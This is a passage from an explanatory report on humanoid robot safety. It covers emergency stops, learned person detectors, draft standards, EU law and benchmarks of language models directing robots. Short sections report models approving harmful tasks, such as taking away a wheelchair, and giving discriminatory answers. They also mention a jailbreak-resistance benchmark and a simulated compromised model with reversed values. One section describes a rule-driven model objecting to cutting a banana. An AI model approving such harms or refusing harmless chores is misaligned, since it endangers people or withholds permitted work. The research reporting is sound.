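About 28% of the states in the regularly sampled simulation data were unsafe, so an emergency stop at a random moment during ordinary work would have ended in a collision or a fall more than a quarter of the time. The researchers report that most of these failures were upper-body collisions while the legs stayed still. The fallback controller has no information about the robot's surroundings, so it may lower an arm into the conveyor. These collisions are consistent with the 12 successful trials at Siemens, where success meant only that the robot did not fall.

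The monitor's warnings increase when the robot picks something up or puts it down, and decrease while it walks steadily. If the monitor stopped the robot before every unsafe state, as the researchers suggest it eventually could, the robot might never reach the conveyor. A better fallback would pull the arm clear before stopping the robot. Sun and colleagues propose a similar recovery movement that first returns the robot to a state from which it can stop safely.

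*Knowing Their Limits*, a Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute article about the project, reports that for now the monitor warns a human operator. It adds that after a successful stop, someone can attach the standing robot to a support harness and then switch off the power.

### A floor with more grip

Sun and colleagues also tested the monitor after changing the simulator's physics. Changing the joints' damping and stiffness made little difference. When they increased the friction, the share of unsafe states that the monitor detected fell from 88.8% to 74.7%.

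The feet normally slip a little during hard braking, which reduces the robot's momentum. If extra grip prevents this slipping, the momentum tips the robot over the edge of its foot. The monitor had not learned to predict this.

The overall figure understates the problem, because the monitor seems to have missed nearly all of the new failures. Unsafe states rose from 305 to 368 in every 1,000, an increase of 63, while those the monitor missed rose from about 34 to 93, an increase of 59. The two sets of test states are not identical, so the comparison is approximate. The monitor had learned where the arms would hit the conveyor but could not predict falls on an unfamiliar floor, which are probably the greater danger to a bystander. A new rubber mat in the cell would be a reason to test the monitor again.

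### Whether 99% accuracy meets SIL 2

The monitor recognised 99.38% of the unsafe states in simulation at the most cautious of six threshold settings. Sun and colleagues say a reliability above 99% "fundamentally satisfies" the risk reduction that SIL 2 requires.

SIL 2 for machinery means between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, whereas the monitor's accuracy is the share of states it classifies correctly. Converting one to the other requires knowing how often the robot needs the protection. If the robot needed it once an hour and the monitor missed 0.62% of those occasions, there would be 0.0062 dangerous failures per hour, about 6,200 times the SIL 2 limit. To stay within the limit, the robot could need the monitor at most about once every eight and a half months of continuous operation.

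The 99% may come from a scale in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics. That scale covers functions needed no more than once a year, such as closing a shutdown valve in a chemical plant, and allows a SIL 2 function to fail up to once in 100 demands. A humanoid that reaches towards a conveyor all day would need its safety function much more often than once a year, so that scale doesn't fit it.

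The monitor would have other problems even if the demand were rare. At the 99.38% setting, it recognised only 62.05% of the safe states, so it would interrupt work constantly. On the robot data, it missed 5.9% of the unsafe states, so it fell short of the researchers' own 99% mark. SIL also covers hardware fault tolerance and how developers avoid design errors, and a test of prediction accuracy measures neither.

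The claim does not hold up, and the Siemens paper on the test cell, co-written by three of the monitor's developers, does not repeat it. The monitor could still be useful. An operator who knows that a stop would probably fail can wait half a second for the robot to straighten up, and a designer can use the map of unsafe states to decide where to put the conveyor.

### A standard in draft

No published international safety standard covers these machines in factories. *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice from the British standards body BSI of a proposed new standard, explains why the existing ones do not fit. The standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial use. Prather and Keller found one US standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08-1, that could include legged robots. It requires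 stability during travel, but the only danger it covers is a heavy or outstretched load tipping the robot over.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation (stage 30.20). According to ISO (2026), the next version and the final draft after it each need approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, an article by Novanta, a component supplier that belongs to the working group, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That would mean publication in mid-2028. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* records a parallel European project, which began in January 2026.

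The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access, so it would not cover NEO in a kitchen or a G1 performing kicks in an amusement park show. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A second part will cover complete installations, such as the Siemens cell with its curtain and conveyor.

Novanta says the working group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. Such a standard would not tie manufacturers to today's balancing methods, but an outcome such as "stops without falling" needs a test that different laboratories can repeat. When Prather and Keller wrote in 2025, no standard test of a humanoid's balance existed. They recommend developing the tests and the safety limits together. For the G1, a useful test would trigger stops at every point in the step, on several types of floor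 and with different loads, and count collisions as well as falls.

### Fewer stops, wheels and softer falls

Making fewer full stops is one way to reduce the danger of stopping. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans of FORT Robotics argues that a humanoid should slow down, change its route or pause before it resorts to a full stop. Bivans's company has a commercial interest in robot safety systems, but the physics supports part of the argument. In the simple model above, halving the walking speed halves how far ahead the robot has to put its foot, so a robot that has already slowed down is easier to stop. The robot still needs a reliable full stop in case it detects a person late.

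A robot on a wide, stable wheeled base stays upright when it loses power, so contactors can cut its power as usual. If the base extends 25 cm in front of a centre of mass 70 cm high, the robot can brake at up to about 3.5 metres per second squared before it starts to tip. From 1 metre per second, it could stop in about 0.3 seconds and 14 cm. ISO is preparing a separate standard for industrial mobile robots of this kind. A robot on two side-by-side wheels still has to balance. Legs seem to add little in the Siemens cell, which has a flat floor and fixed stations, though they might be useful in a factory with stairs.

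If a fall is unavoidable, the robot may still be able to soften the impact. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network to detect when a G1 can no longer recover and another to control its landing. Compared with unprotected falls, this cut peak contact force by 68.3% and peak joint torque by 78.4%. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a researcher pushed over a G1 that was walking in place, and the robot braced itself against the ground with its limbs.

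Both methods protect the robot. During training, Meng and colleagues gave impacts on the head and hands a penalty weight of 1,000 and impacts on the torso, thighs and elbows a weight of 0.5, because the head and hands are expensive to repair. The robot therefore learns to land on its sturdiest parts, which may hurt a person underneath more than other parts would. A different penalty could teach it to fall away from people, but the robot would have to know where they were. It would also have little time to react, since Meng and colleagues label only the last 100 ms before impact as certain falling. That is also too short for a bystander to get out of the way.

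Controlled falling also needs power, so it cannot help after a category 0 stop, but padding can. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes fall tests on another humanoid, the PM01, that included loss of power. Protective material reduced the area of the robot's surface under more than 10 megapascals of pressure, from 674.8 to 142.6 square centimetres. Ten megapascals is 1,000 N/cm², more than three times the highest clamping limit for a hand. A body is softer than a floor and would spread the load more, but the tests show only that the robot survives, not whether a person would.

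Kneeling or sitting down comes closest to the conventional safe state. If the robot can reach a low pose that it holds without power, the controller can switch off the motors, which makes the halt a category 1 stop. The robot also has a shorter distance to fall if it loses its balance on the way down. But the movement depends on the balancing policy, takes time and could trap a foot or a hand under a knee.

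*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A person who appears 1.5 metres away and walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second reaches it in less than a second, so it has to detect them almost immediately to be on its knees in time.

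## A humanoid that relies on learned detection of people, and the European law for such machines

Agility Robotics, the Oregon company that makes the kneeling humanoid, used to separate its robots from people with barriers. It intends this new model, Digit 5, to work without barriers, so people's safety will depend on software trained on examples to recognize them.

### The earlier Digit and its barriers

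Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company added protection to its humanoid robot Digit in stages. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over if it lost contact with the controller. The next version had a safety controller on board, which could step in if the main software made a mistake, and a pendant that let the customer's staff intervene. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that this version also had a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors on until Digit can stop without falling.

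The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025) gives the onboard controller's rating as PL d. As in the Siemens cell, a good controller rating does not establish how often the robot loses its balance while stopping. Agility concedes that these measures did not guarantee the safety of people around Digit, so it put every deployed robot behind barriers.

The barriers take up a lot of floor space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that each robot needs a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If he meant feet, the enclosures for 150 robots in a warehouse would cover about 2,800 square metres.

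### What Agility has shown of Digit 5

Agility announced Digit 5 on 15 September 2026. According to the press release quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026), the robot monitors for people using AI algorithms and several kinds of sensor, and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". It also warns people with lights and sounds when it is about to move.

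*Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) gives the robot's weight as 284 pounds (129 kg), about twice that of the earlier model, and its height as nearly six feet. If its centre of mass dropped 80 cm in a fall, the robot would release about 1,000 joules, five times the figure for the small G1 in the Siemens cell.

Agility calls its goal "cooperative safety" and defines it as working in the same space as people, at a safe distance, without barriers. This doesn't include sharing a workbench. Diez, however, describes it as the ability to work "in close proximity with people", and a customer who heard only that could expect the robot to work closer to people than the definition covers.

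Reports of the launch describe a video of the robot's responses but give no figure for how often it fails to detect someone. In an interview in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility calls cooperative safety a hard problem and says "we have solved it". The company also cites more than 65,000 hours of operation, but those hours came from earlier models behind barriers, so they provide little evidence about whether the new detector works.

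The approval that Agility advertises also belongs to an earlier model. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that Digit passed a field evaluation by a private, OSHA-recognised laboratory at an e-commerce warehouse. Such evaluations cover mechanical, electrical and interaction hazards at a single site. Agility acknowledges that the evaluation applies to only one site but still calls Digit "regulatory-approved", although OSHA itself does not approve robots.

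Digit 5's detector will run on a computer and safety software from the chipmaker NVIDIA, both part of its Halos for Robotics package. When NVIDIA (2026) announced the package in June, the testing company TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the package's main parts for "certification readiness". Agility planned to have NVIDIA's own inspection laboratory examine Digit's safety software, AI and cybersecurity before an outside body certified the robot. The launch reports don't mention a certificate from an outside body.

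In November 2025, Agility was aiming for full commercial availability of the robot in early 2027, according to OODAloop. Koetsier now puts early access in mid-2027 and wider availability in late 2027.

### Why a trained detector has no failure rate

A trained detector, unlike a contactor, can fail even when all its components work. It may miss someone who is kneeling behind a pallet, wearing dark clothes in a dim aisle, or carrying a box that hides their head and chest.

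Such a miss is a systematic fault, so every robot with the same software is likely to repeat it in the same conditions. Engineers usually guard against such faults by specifying exactly what the software must do and checking the program against that specification. But nobody can write a rule that picks out a person in every possible image, so a collection of example images takes the place of the specification. If a posture is missing from the collection, the gap may go unnoticed until a robot encounters someone in that posture.

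Taking more images helps less than it might seem, because a detector tends to repeat its errors when the images are similar. If a camera takes ten images a second, someone who kneels for a second looks almost the same in all ten, so a detector that misses them in the first will probably miss them in the rest. If the errors were independent, a detector that misses a person in one image out of ten would miss them in all ten images only once in ten billion times.

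A measured error rate also holds only for the conditions of the test. It can change when staff wear winter coats or the lamps are replaced. Agility Robotics accepts this and wants developers to measure a model's performance, identify its limitations and keep monitoring it after deployment. The company is helping to write ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on the subject.

### How many encounters a test needs

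If a detector misses nobody in n independent encounters, engineers can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/n. The table applies this to a robot that meets people ten times an hour.

| Highest acceptable miss rate | Encounters needed without a miss | Hours at ten encounters an hour | Misses per hour at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 10⁻² |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
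| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3 million | 10⁻⁶ |

The last row corresponds to the upper limit for PL d. A fleet of 150 robots working 20 hours a day would need about two years and nine months to collect that many encounters. A single miss would raise the number required to about 47 million, and the count would have to start again if the detector were retrained. If the new detector had run for all of Agility's 65,000 hours without a miss, that would support only PL a.

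Hours with nobody nearby do not count towards these totals, because they test only for false alarms and not whether the robot detects people. Three hundred such hours without a false alarm would show, with 95% confidence, that the detector raises fewer than one per 100 hours. That rate matters to a warehouse manager because a false alarm makes a robot sit down unnecessarily.

The fleet could safely collect data on encounters with people while it is still behind barriers, with the detector running but not controlling anything. This would require a separate record of everyone who came near, because the detector's own data would omit anyone it missed.

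The encounters also have to vary, because 10,000 meetings with the same colleague in the same yellow vest are not 10,000 independent tests. Suppose someone is crouching in one encounter in 10,000, and the detector misses one crouching person in 100. Even if it never misses anyone who is standing, it misses one person per million encounters, ten times the rate in the last row.

Engineers can test a known weakness much faster by staging it than by waiting for it to occur. If the robot detected all of 3,000 different crouching people placed in front of it, they could be fairly sure that crouching added no more than one miss in ten million encounters. They would need to know that crouching matters and how often it happens. Simulated camera images, which NVIDIA offers for testing, can multiply the cases, but they test the detector only on simulated people.

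A missed detection does not always lead to injury, because the person may step aside or the robot may be walking the other way. Designers can account for this in the risk assessment. They can also reduce the number of encounters by giving robots and people separate aisles, which lowers the required detection performance in direct proportion.

### Two sensors that miss the same person

Adding a second sensor could get round these numbers if the two sensors' errors are unrelated. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one person in 1,000, both would then miss the same person only once in a million encounters. Engineers could test each sensor on 3,000 people and multiply the results.

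The multiplication fails when one cause defeats both sensors. A pallet hides a person from the camera and the scanner alike, and very dark clothing can weaken the signal in both. If p is each sensor's miss rate and c is the share of misses with a common cause, the rate at which both miss is:

joint miss rate = c × p + ((1 − c) × p)²

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both sensors miss the person |
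|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 2,000 |

If the two sensors share only a tenth of their misses, they both miss a person a hundred times as often as they would if their misses were independent. Adding a third sensor to the robot would barely help if the same pallet blocked its view. To support a joint miss rate of one in a million, engineers would have to test the sensors together on three million encounters.

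A sensor mounted away from the robot may help more than a better one on it. In October 2026 Agility announced a partnership with FORT Robotics that includes "outside-in" sensing, which supplements Digit's own sensors with external ones (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*). A ceiling camera could detect a person hidden behind a pallet or approaching a blind corner. In the second case, a robot that needs a second or more to sit down would have a better chance of doing so before the person arrives.

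### A simple controller above the learned detector

Because nobody can fully check a trained network, designers usually put a simpler program in charge of the safety decision. NVIDIA describes such an arrangement for cameras mounted around a worksite:

1. Learned software finds and tracks people and vehicles in the camera images, and reports events such as a person entering a loading area.
2. A monitor checks whether the images are still usable. It raises an alert if something blocks a camera, the connection drops or the lighting differs too much from the training conditions.
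3. Another program combines the events from several cameras and discards any that are out of date or too uncertain.
4. A decision program with a fixed set of states and rules orders a stop, changes the robot's speed, or switches the robot's own protection off and on. It runs on a part of the chip that is physically separate from the AI.

The decision program is short enough for engineers to check every path through it, and it keeps working even if the AI software crashes. If the monitor raises an alert, the program falls back to the robot's onboard protection.

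But the arrangement cannot catch a confident mistake on an ordinary image. If the detector misses a person in normal lighting with a clean camera and reports an empty aisle, the decision program follows its rules and lets the robot walk on. The third step can also add misses, because it makes sense to require high confidence before accepting that an area is clear, but applying the same threshold to a possible person would discard an uncertain warning.

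NVIDIA's example is an automated forklift loading a trailer. The forklift's sensors often misclassify the cargo and trailer walls as obstacles, so the system switches off the onboard protection while the cameras detect nobody in the loading area. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept. The design may well speed up loading, but if the cameras miss a worker, the onboard protection that might have stopped the forklift is off.

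A safer rule is to let the learned detector make the robot more cautious but never less. A plain distance sensor would then stop the robot for anything close by, whether or not the software recognised a person. But Digit has to walk up to shelves and conveyors, so Agility wants it to tell a human from a stone pillar. One compromise would be to give the robot a map of fixed objects and have it treat anything not on the map as a person. It would stop for many stray boxes, but also for a worker in a posture missing from the training data.

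NVIDIA describes the separate part of the chip as "SIL 3 capable", but a detector running on the same chip can miss one person in 1,000.

### Who checks the detector under European law

The Machinery Regulation lets most manufacturers assess their own machines, but an outside body must assess six categories, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Most of these are familiar hazards such as vehicle lifts, but the fifth is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The sixth is machines with such systems built in, for which the outside body assesses only the learned system.

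The definitions in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) do not explain "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a detector that stops learning before it leaves the factory. On a narrow reading, it means software that keeps changing in use, which would exclude a frozen detector and Agility could assess it without a third party. On a broad reading, training counts as evolution because the detector's behaviour came from examples rather than from programmers.

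The narrow reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word, but the broad one fits the Regulation's purpose better. The Regulation requires outside assessment partly because existing methods of assessing risk are uncertain, and a frozen detector causes just as much of that uncertainty. A cautious manufacturer would therefore plan for an outside assessment.

The outside assessor, called a notified body, can examine a sample of the design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or check each machine. Under European Union law, it may not design, manufacture or supply the products it assesses. NVIDIA supplies the computer and part of the software for Digit's detector, so a certificate from NVIDIA's inspection laboratory could support Agility's application but could not replace the notified body's decision.

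### The 2026 amendment and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate requirements for high-risk AI, including rules on training data, human oversight and accuracy. Learned safety functions in machinery were due to come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The EU changed this with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendment covers both laws, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

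EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, says that machinery no longer has to directly meet the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems, so in principle a manufacturer needs only one conformity assessment. KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, adds in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the European Commission must now write the AI requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation.

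The online guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* says these additions should apply by 2 August 2028 and that manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime. A Digit 5 sold in late 2027 would therefore have to meet the Machinery Regulation's existing rules on learned systems, but not yet the detailed rules on training data. The training-data rules directly affect whether the examples include enough people who are crouching, using a wheelchair or half hidden.

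### Applying the law to Digit 5

Suppose Agility delivers a Digit 5 to a European warehouse in the second half of 2027. The legal assessment would go roughly as follows:

1. The Machinery Regulation applies because the robot reaches the market after 20 January 2027. An exemption for research machines covers only temporary use in laboratories, so an early-access trial in a working warehouse would not qualify.
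2. The detector performs a safety function, because a failure could increase the risk to people.
3. Agility builds the detector into its own robot, so it belongs in the sixth category if it counts as self-evolving. If another company sold the detector separately as a safety component, that company would need the assessment under the fifth.
4. No harmonised standard for walking robots exists yet. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises manufacturers to assess risks against current technical standards and to take account of the state of science and technology. Agility could use the draft of ISO 25785-1, but following a draft does not create a legal presumption that the robot complies.
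5. A notified body assesses the detector, and Agility documents that the rest of the robot meets the essential safety requirements. It can then declare conformity and attach the CE mark.

CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, explains that the requirements on mobile machines oblige an autonomous machine to travel safely in a defined area, using either physical borders or obstacle detection. The earlier Digit relied on borders, and Digit 5 would rely on detection. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also not act beyond their "defined task and movement space", so Agility could not let Digit 5 enter a neighbouring aisle to find work.

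### Stopping, supervision and planned actions

Under the European Union's rules, a machine that has come to a normal stop must cut the energy to its motors. Digit 5 would fall if it did this while standing, but the Regulation also allows an operational stop that leaves the power on, as long as the control system monitors and maintains the standstill. Sitting may be simpler if the robot can hold the posture without power, but the launch reports do not include this detail.

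In automatic mode, a machine may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. Digit 5 could therefore stand up again when it no longer detects the person. But someone kneeling beside the seated robot to pick something up may be too low or too close for its cameras to see. The robot therefore needs the same check before it moves as a robot that has struck somebody.

Under the Regulation, an interruption of the power supply or a communication link also "shall not lead to hazardous situations". The earlier Digit that fell when it lost contact with its external controller would have had difficulty meeting this requirement. Digit 5 has its safety controller on board, which solves the problem of a lost link. If its battery were failing, it would need enough reserve power to sit down, and a sudden electrical fault could still make it fall. Agility would have to show how it protects people from such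 a fall, for example by keeping the robot farther from them than its own height.

Autonomous mobile machines also need a supervisory function that lets a supervisor receive information and alerts from a distance, stop or restart the machine, or send it to a safe position. The supervisor may stop, restart or move the machine only if they can see its movements and working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working. The machine must not operate when this function is inactive.

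Agility's cloud platform offers remote monitoring, and FORT's pendant lets a manager on site stop a robot, but neither establishes how many robots one person can supervise. The number of alerts would probably set that limit. If each of 500 robots raised one alert per 20-hour day, a supervisor would receive 25 an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes, which would leave little time to look round each working area before a restart.

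A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also communicate its planned actions to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why". Digit 5's lights and sounds may show that it is about to move, but operators cannot learn the reason from a tone. A short spoken message such as "sitting down, person nearby" would come closer to meeting the requirement. In this law, operators are people who run, clean or maintain the machine. A warehouse worker who walks past may not be one, although they need the information just as much.

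Finally, the manufacturer must make it possible to record the software's safety-related decisions and store this data for one year, so that authorities can check compliance. If the detector missed a worker, the entry for that moment might be only "area clear". Agility would also need to keep the camera images to find out why the detector failed. The Regulation gives national authorities a right to the data if they make a reasoned request, but it gives no such right to an injured worker.

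### The United States and China

US law puts the main duty on the employer, so a Digit 5 can be sold to a US warehouse without review by a government-appointed assessor. OSHA's General Duty Clause requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards, and customers such as Amazon have laboratories inspect robots on site. The clause may be difficult to apply to a detector's unknown weaknesses, because an undocumented hazard is hard to call recognised.

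US standards for humanoid robots are voluntary. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*, a trade comparison, lists R15.06-2025 (the US version of ISO 10218) and TR R15.108 (a guide to analysing the hazards of legged and other balancing robots). Agility brings practical experience to the guide, which it helps to write, but it also has an interest in requirements that its own robot can meet.

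China's industry ministry presented a framework of standards for humanoid robots on 28 February 2026. According to Robot Today, more than 120 research institutes, companies and users developed it, including the robot makers Unitree and AgiBot. The framework's six parts cover terminology, AI models and computing, components, complete machines, safety and ethics, and applications. Under the safety part, designers are to prioritize people in public or mixed spaces.

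A framework of this kind mainly sets out which detailed standards belong together, and many of those still have to be written, though Robot Today calls this one a complete national standard. It also grades a robot's intelligence from level 1 to level 5, but a warehouse could not learn from a high grade how often the robot fails to detect a crouching worker. The grade has no standing in the US system either, so a company installing a Chinese humanoid there would have to assess the robot, the task and the workspace from the beginning.

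## Robots directed by language models: judging what could hurt someone

A robot that detects everyone in the room and moves safely can still hurt someone if the task it is asked to do is dangerous. For example, an arm can move slowly and stay within every force limit while it puts a hot pan beside a toddler or pours two incompatible cleaning products into one bucket.

A controller can check a motion against limits such as maximum speed and force, but whether a task is harmful depends on what the objects are, who might touch them and what happens afterwards. Putting a pan on a low table is fine if the pan is cold or there are no children in the house. The serving robot in Pocheon burned a boy with the soup it carried, and no limit on contact force would have prevented that.

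Engineers can assess a factory robot arm's task in advance because the arm repeats it all day, but nobody can list everything a family might ask a household robot to do. Developers therefore increasingly use large language models, trained on huge amounts of text and often images, to interpret requests and plan chores. Some of these models also control the robot's movements. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published a series of tests of how well these models recognise physical danger.

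### A test built from injury reports

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced ASIMOV, the first of these tests, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They use "semantic safety" to mean the many common-sense constraints that nobody can list in full, such as keeping soft toys off a hot stove and peanuts away from someone with an allergy.

One part of the benchmark is based on 338,265 injury records from 2023, collected by a US system that covers about 100 hospitals. In a typical record, a 56-year-old woman cut her finger while cleaning kitchen tongs. A language model turned such records into scenes set just before the accident and wrote actions that would make the injury more or less likely. To make a question harder, the model added a fact to the scene that should reverse the answer.

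Another part starts with ordinary images of homes and offices, recorded by robots and by people wearing cameras. A model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator added it, so nobody had to stage the danger. The model then wrote several contexts for each picture, because the same instruction can be right in one context and wrong in another. A demolition robot may need to pick up the chainsaw, but a robot clearing a dining table should leave it alone.

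The wording of these instructions often revealed the answer without the picture. The researchers therefore collected 59 more scenes by hand, with instructions such as "place finger under this", which nobody can judge without seeing what "this" is. The last part consists of dilemmas, many from science fiction.

A model has to judge whether each instruction is undesirable. Its score is the share of its answers that match human labels, so guessing would score about 50%. The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6% of the time overall and about 90% on the injury questions.

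Wrongly objecting to a safe action, such as slicing bread, lowers a model's score as much as approving a dangerous one, such as handing a child a knife. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they would be.

### Rules written in plain language

Sermanet and colleagues also tested whether written rules improve a model's judgement. While generating each dangerous scene, the model wrote a rule that would have prevented the harm, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The researchers combined thousands of such rules into lists they call constitutions. In the most successful method, a program built the list one rule at a time, skipping any rule that was already covered or that raised an ethical conflict.

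They then revised the rules automatically:

1. A language model invents a situation in which following the rule would lead to a bad result.
2. It amends the rule to handle that situation.
3. It repeats both steps until it finds no more exceptions or reaches a set number of rounds.

The First Law in Isaac Asimov's science fiction forbids a robot to injure a human, so a robot surgeon that followed it strictly might refuse to operate. An amended version of the law requires the robot to minimise harm.

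The researchers put each constitution at the start of the model's prompt and asked the model whether an instruction broke it. They compared 339 constitutions, both with Gemini 1.5 Pro working normally and in a simulation of a compromised model whose sense of good and bad was reversed. The table shows how often the model's answers agreed with people's.

| Rules | Length in characters | Normal model | Compromised model | Average |
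|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Good person" rules, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

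The researchers' headline result of 84.3% is the average of the two conditions. For a normal model, the same rules raised agreement by only 4.1 percentage points, and a much shorter set raised it slightly more. The 4.1-point gain may be overstated, because the researchers picked the best of 339 sets using the same questions. They also gave the model without rules a more ambiguous question, which they acknowledge put it at a disadvantage.

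Long, specific rules helped most when the model was compromised. A rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" still works in that case because the model can apply it without judging what is good. Amendments improved the generated rules but made Asimov's laws worse.

A model can also apply rules too broadly. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because its rules protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues do not recommend any one constitution for all robots, and want people to review and edit the rules before a robot uses them. That is realistic for 32 short rules, but less realistic for the best-scoring set, which is about 50,000 words long.

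### Video, timing and the robot's own limits

A robot has to recognise danger through its cameras early enough to act. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) added 319 text scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images to the benchmark. Five people judged each text scenario and video, and the researchers discarded those on which the judges disagreed too much.

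In one text scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify the most likely injury and its severity, then judge whether telling the grandmother would reduce the risk. The leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, correctly identified the likely injury in 92.3% of cases on average, but the top score for judging the effect of an action was 74%.

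Models recognised risks less accurately in video than in text. Accuracy was 27 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment at which someone could prevent the injury were wrong by 0.75 seconds on average, enough time for a person walking at 1.6 metres per second to cover 1.2 metres.

For the images, the researchers gave each model a description of a robot's limits, such as a maximum load of 20 kg, and asked it to point to the objects the robot could safely handle. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the responses broke a limit. After training on only 200 additional examples, a robotics model broke fewer limits than any of the major models the researchers tested.

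Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2 in July 2026 to interpret video and organise a robot's tasks. Its model card reports significant gains in following safety instructions and monitoring people's safety (Google DeepMind, 2026). In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced another model, which turns images and instructions directly into movements.

On the same day, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test of how well robot models resist deliberate attempts to manipulate them. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gives Google's result for Gemini 4 Argon as 99.5%. This resistance is useful against attackers, but the test doesn't cover dangerous requests made by mistake, such as a tired parent asking the robot to pass a toddler the wrong cup.

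*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of such benchmarks, points out that existing tests of timely responses use simulations or videos. None measures the full time a real robot takes to respond after a danger appears.

### Doing a chore well and doing it safely

Language models are quickly getting better at controlling robots. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that models available before autumn 2026 mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but did better when they supervised a controller trained for the purpose. By November, general language models held the top two places in an index of robot control, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). On the five benchmarks Playground has followed longest, the share of tasks on which the best system succeeded at least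 four times in five rose from a quarter in August to 43% in November.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, the small humanoid used in the Siemens cell. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, kept only the notes and code it wrote, and was then tested on ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

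Astra never failed at playing a toy piano, using an abacus or fitting a part on a conveyor, and these three tasks accounted for 30 of its 61 successes. No model could reliably load a dishwasher, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

These figures do not measure safety, because most of the success conditions are about where objects end up. To water the plants, for example, the robot has to give every pot at least 60 ml and spill no more than 20%. It could still get full marks if it swung the kettle past someone's face.

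*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports results from SafeVLA-Bench, in which researchers checked simulated robots against explicit safety conditions at every stage of a task. Policies that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks were still unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes. In a set of household simulations called RoboCasa, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety condition.

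### Refusing in words, complying with an arm

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2025) found that every language model tested approved at least one seriously harmful task. Models approved taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane, and gave discriminatory answers when they had information about people's identities.

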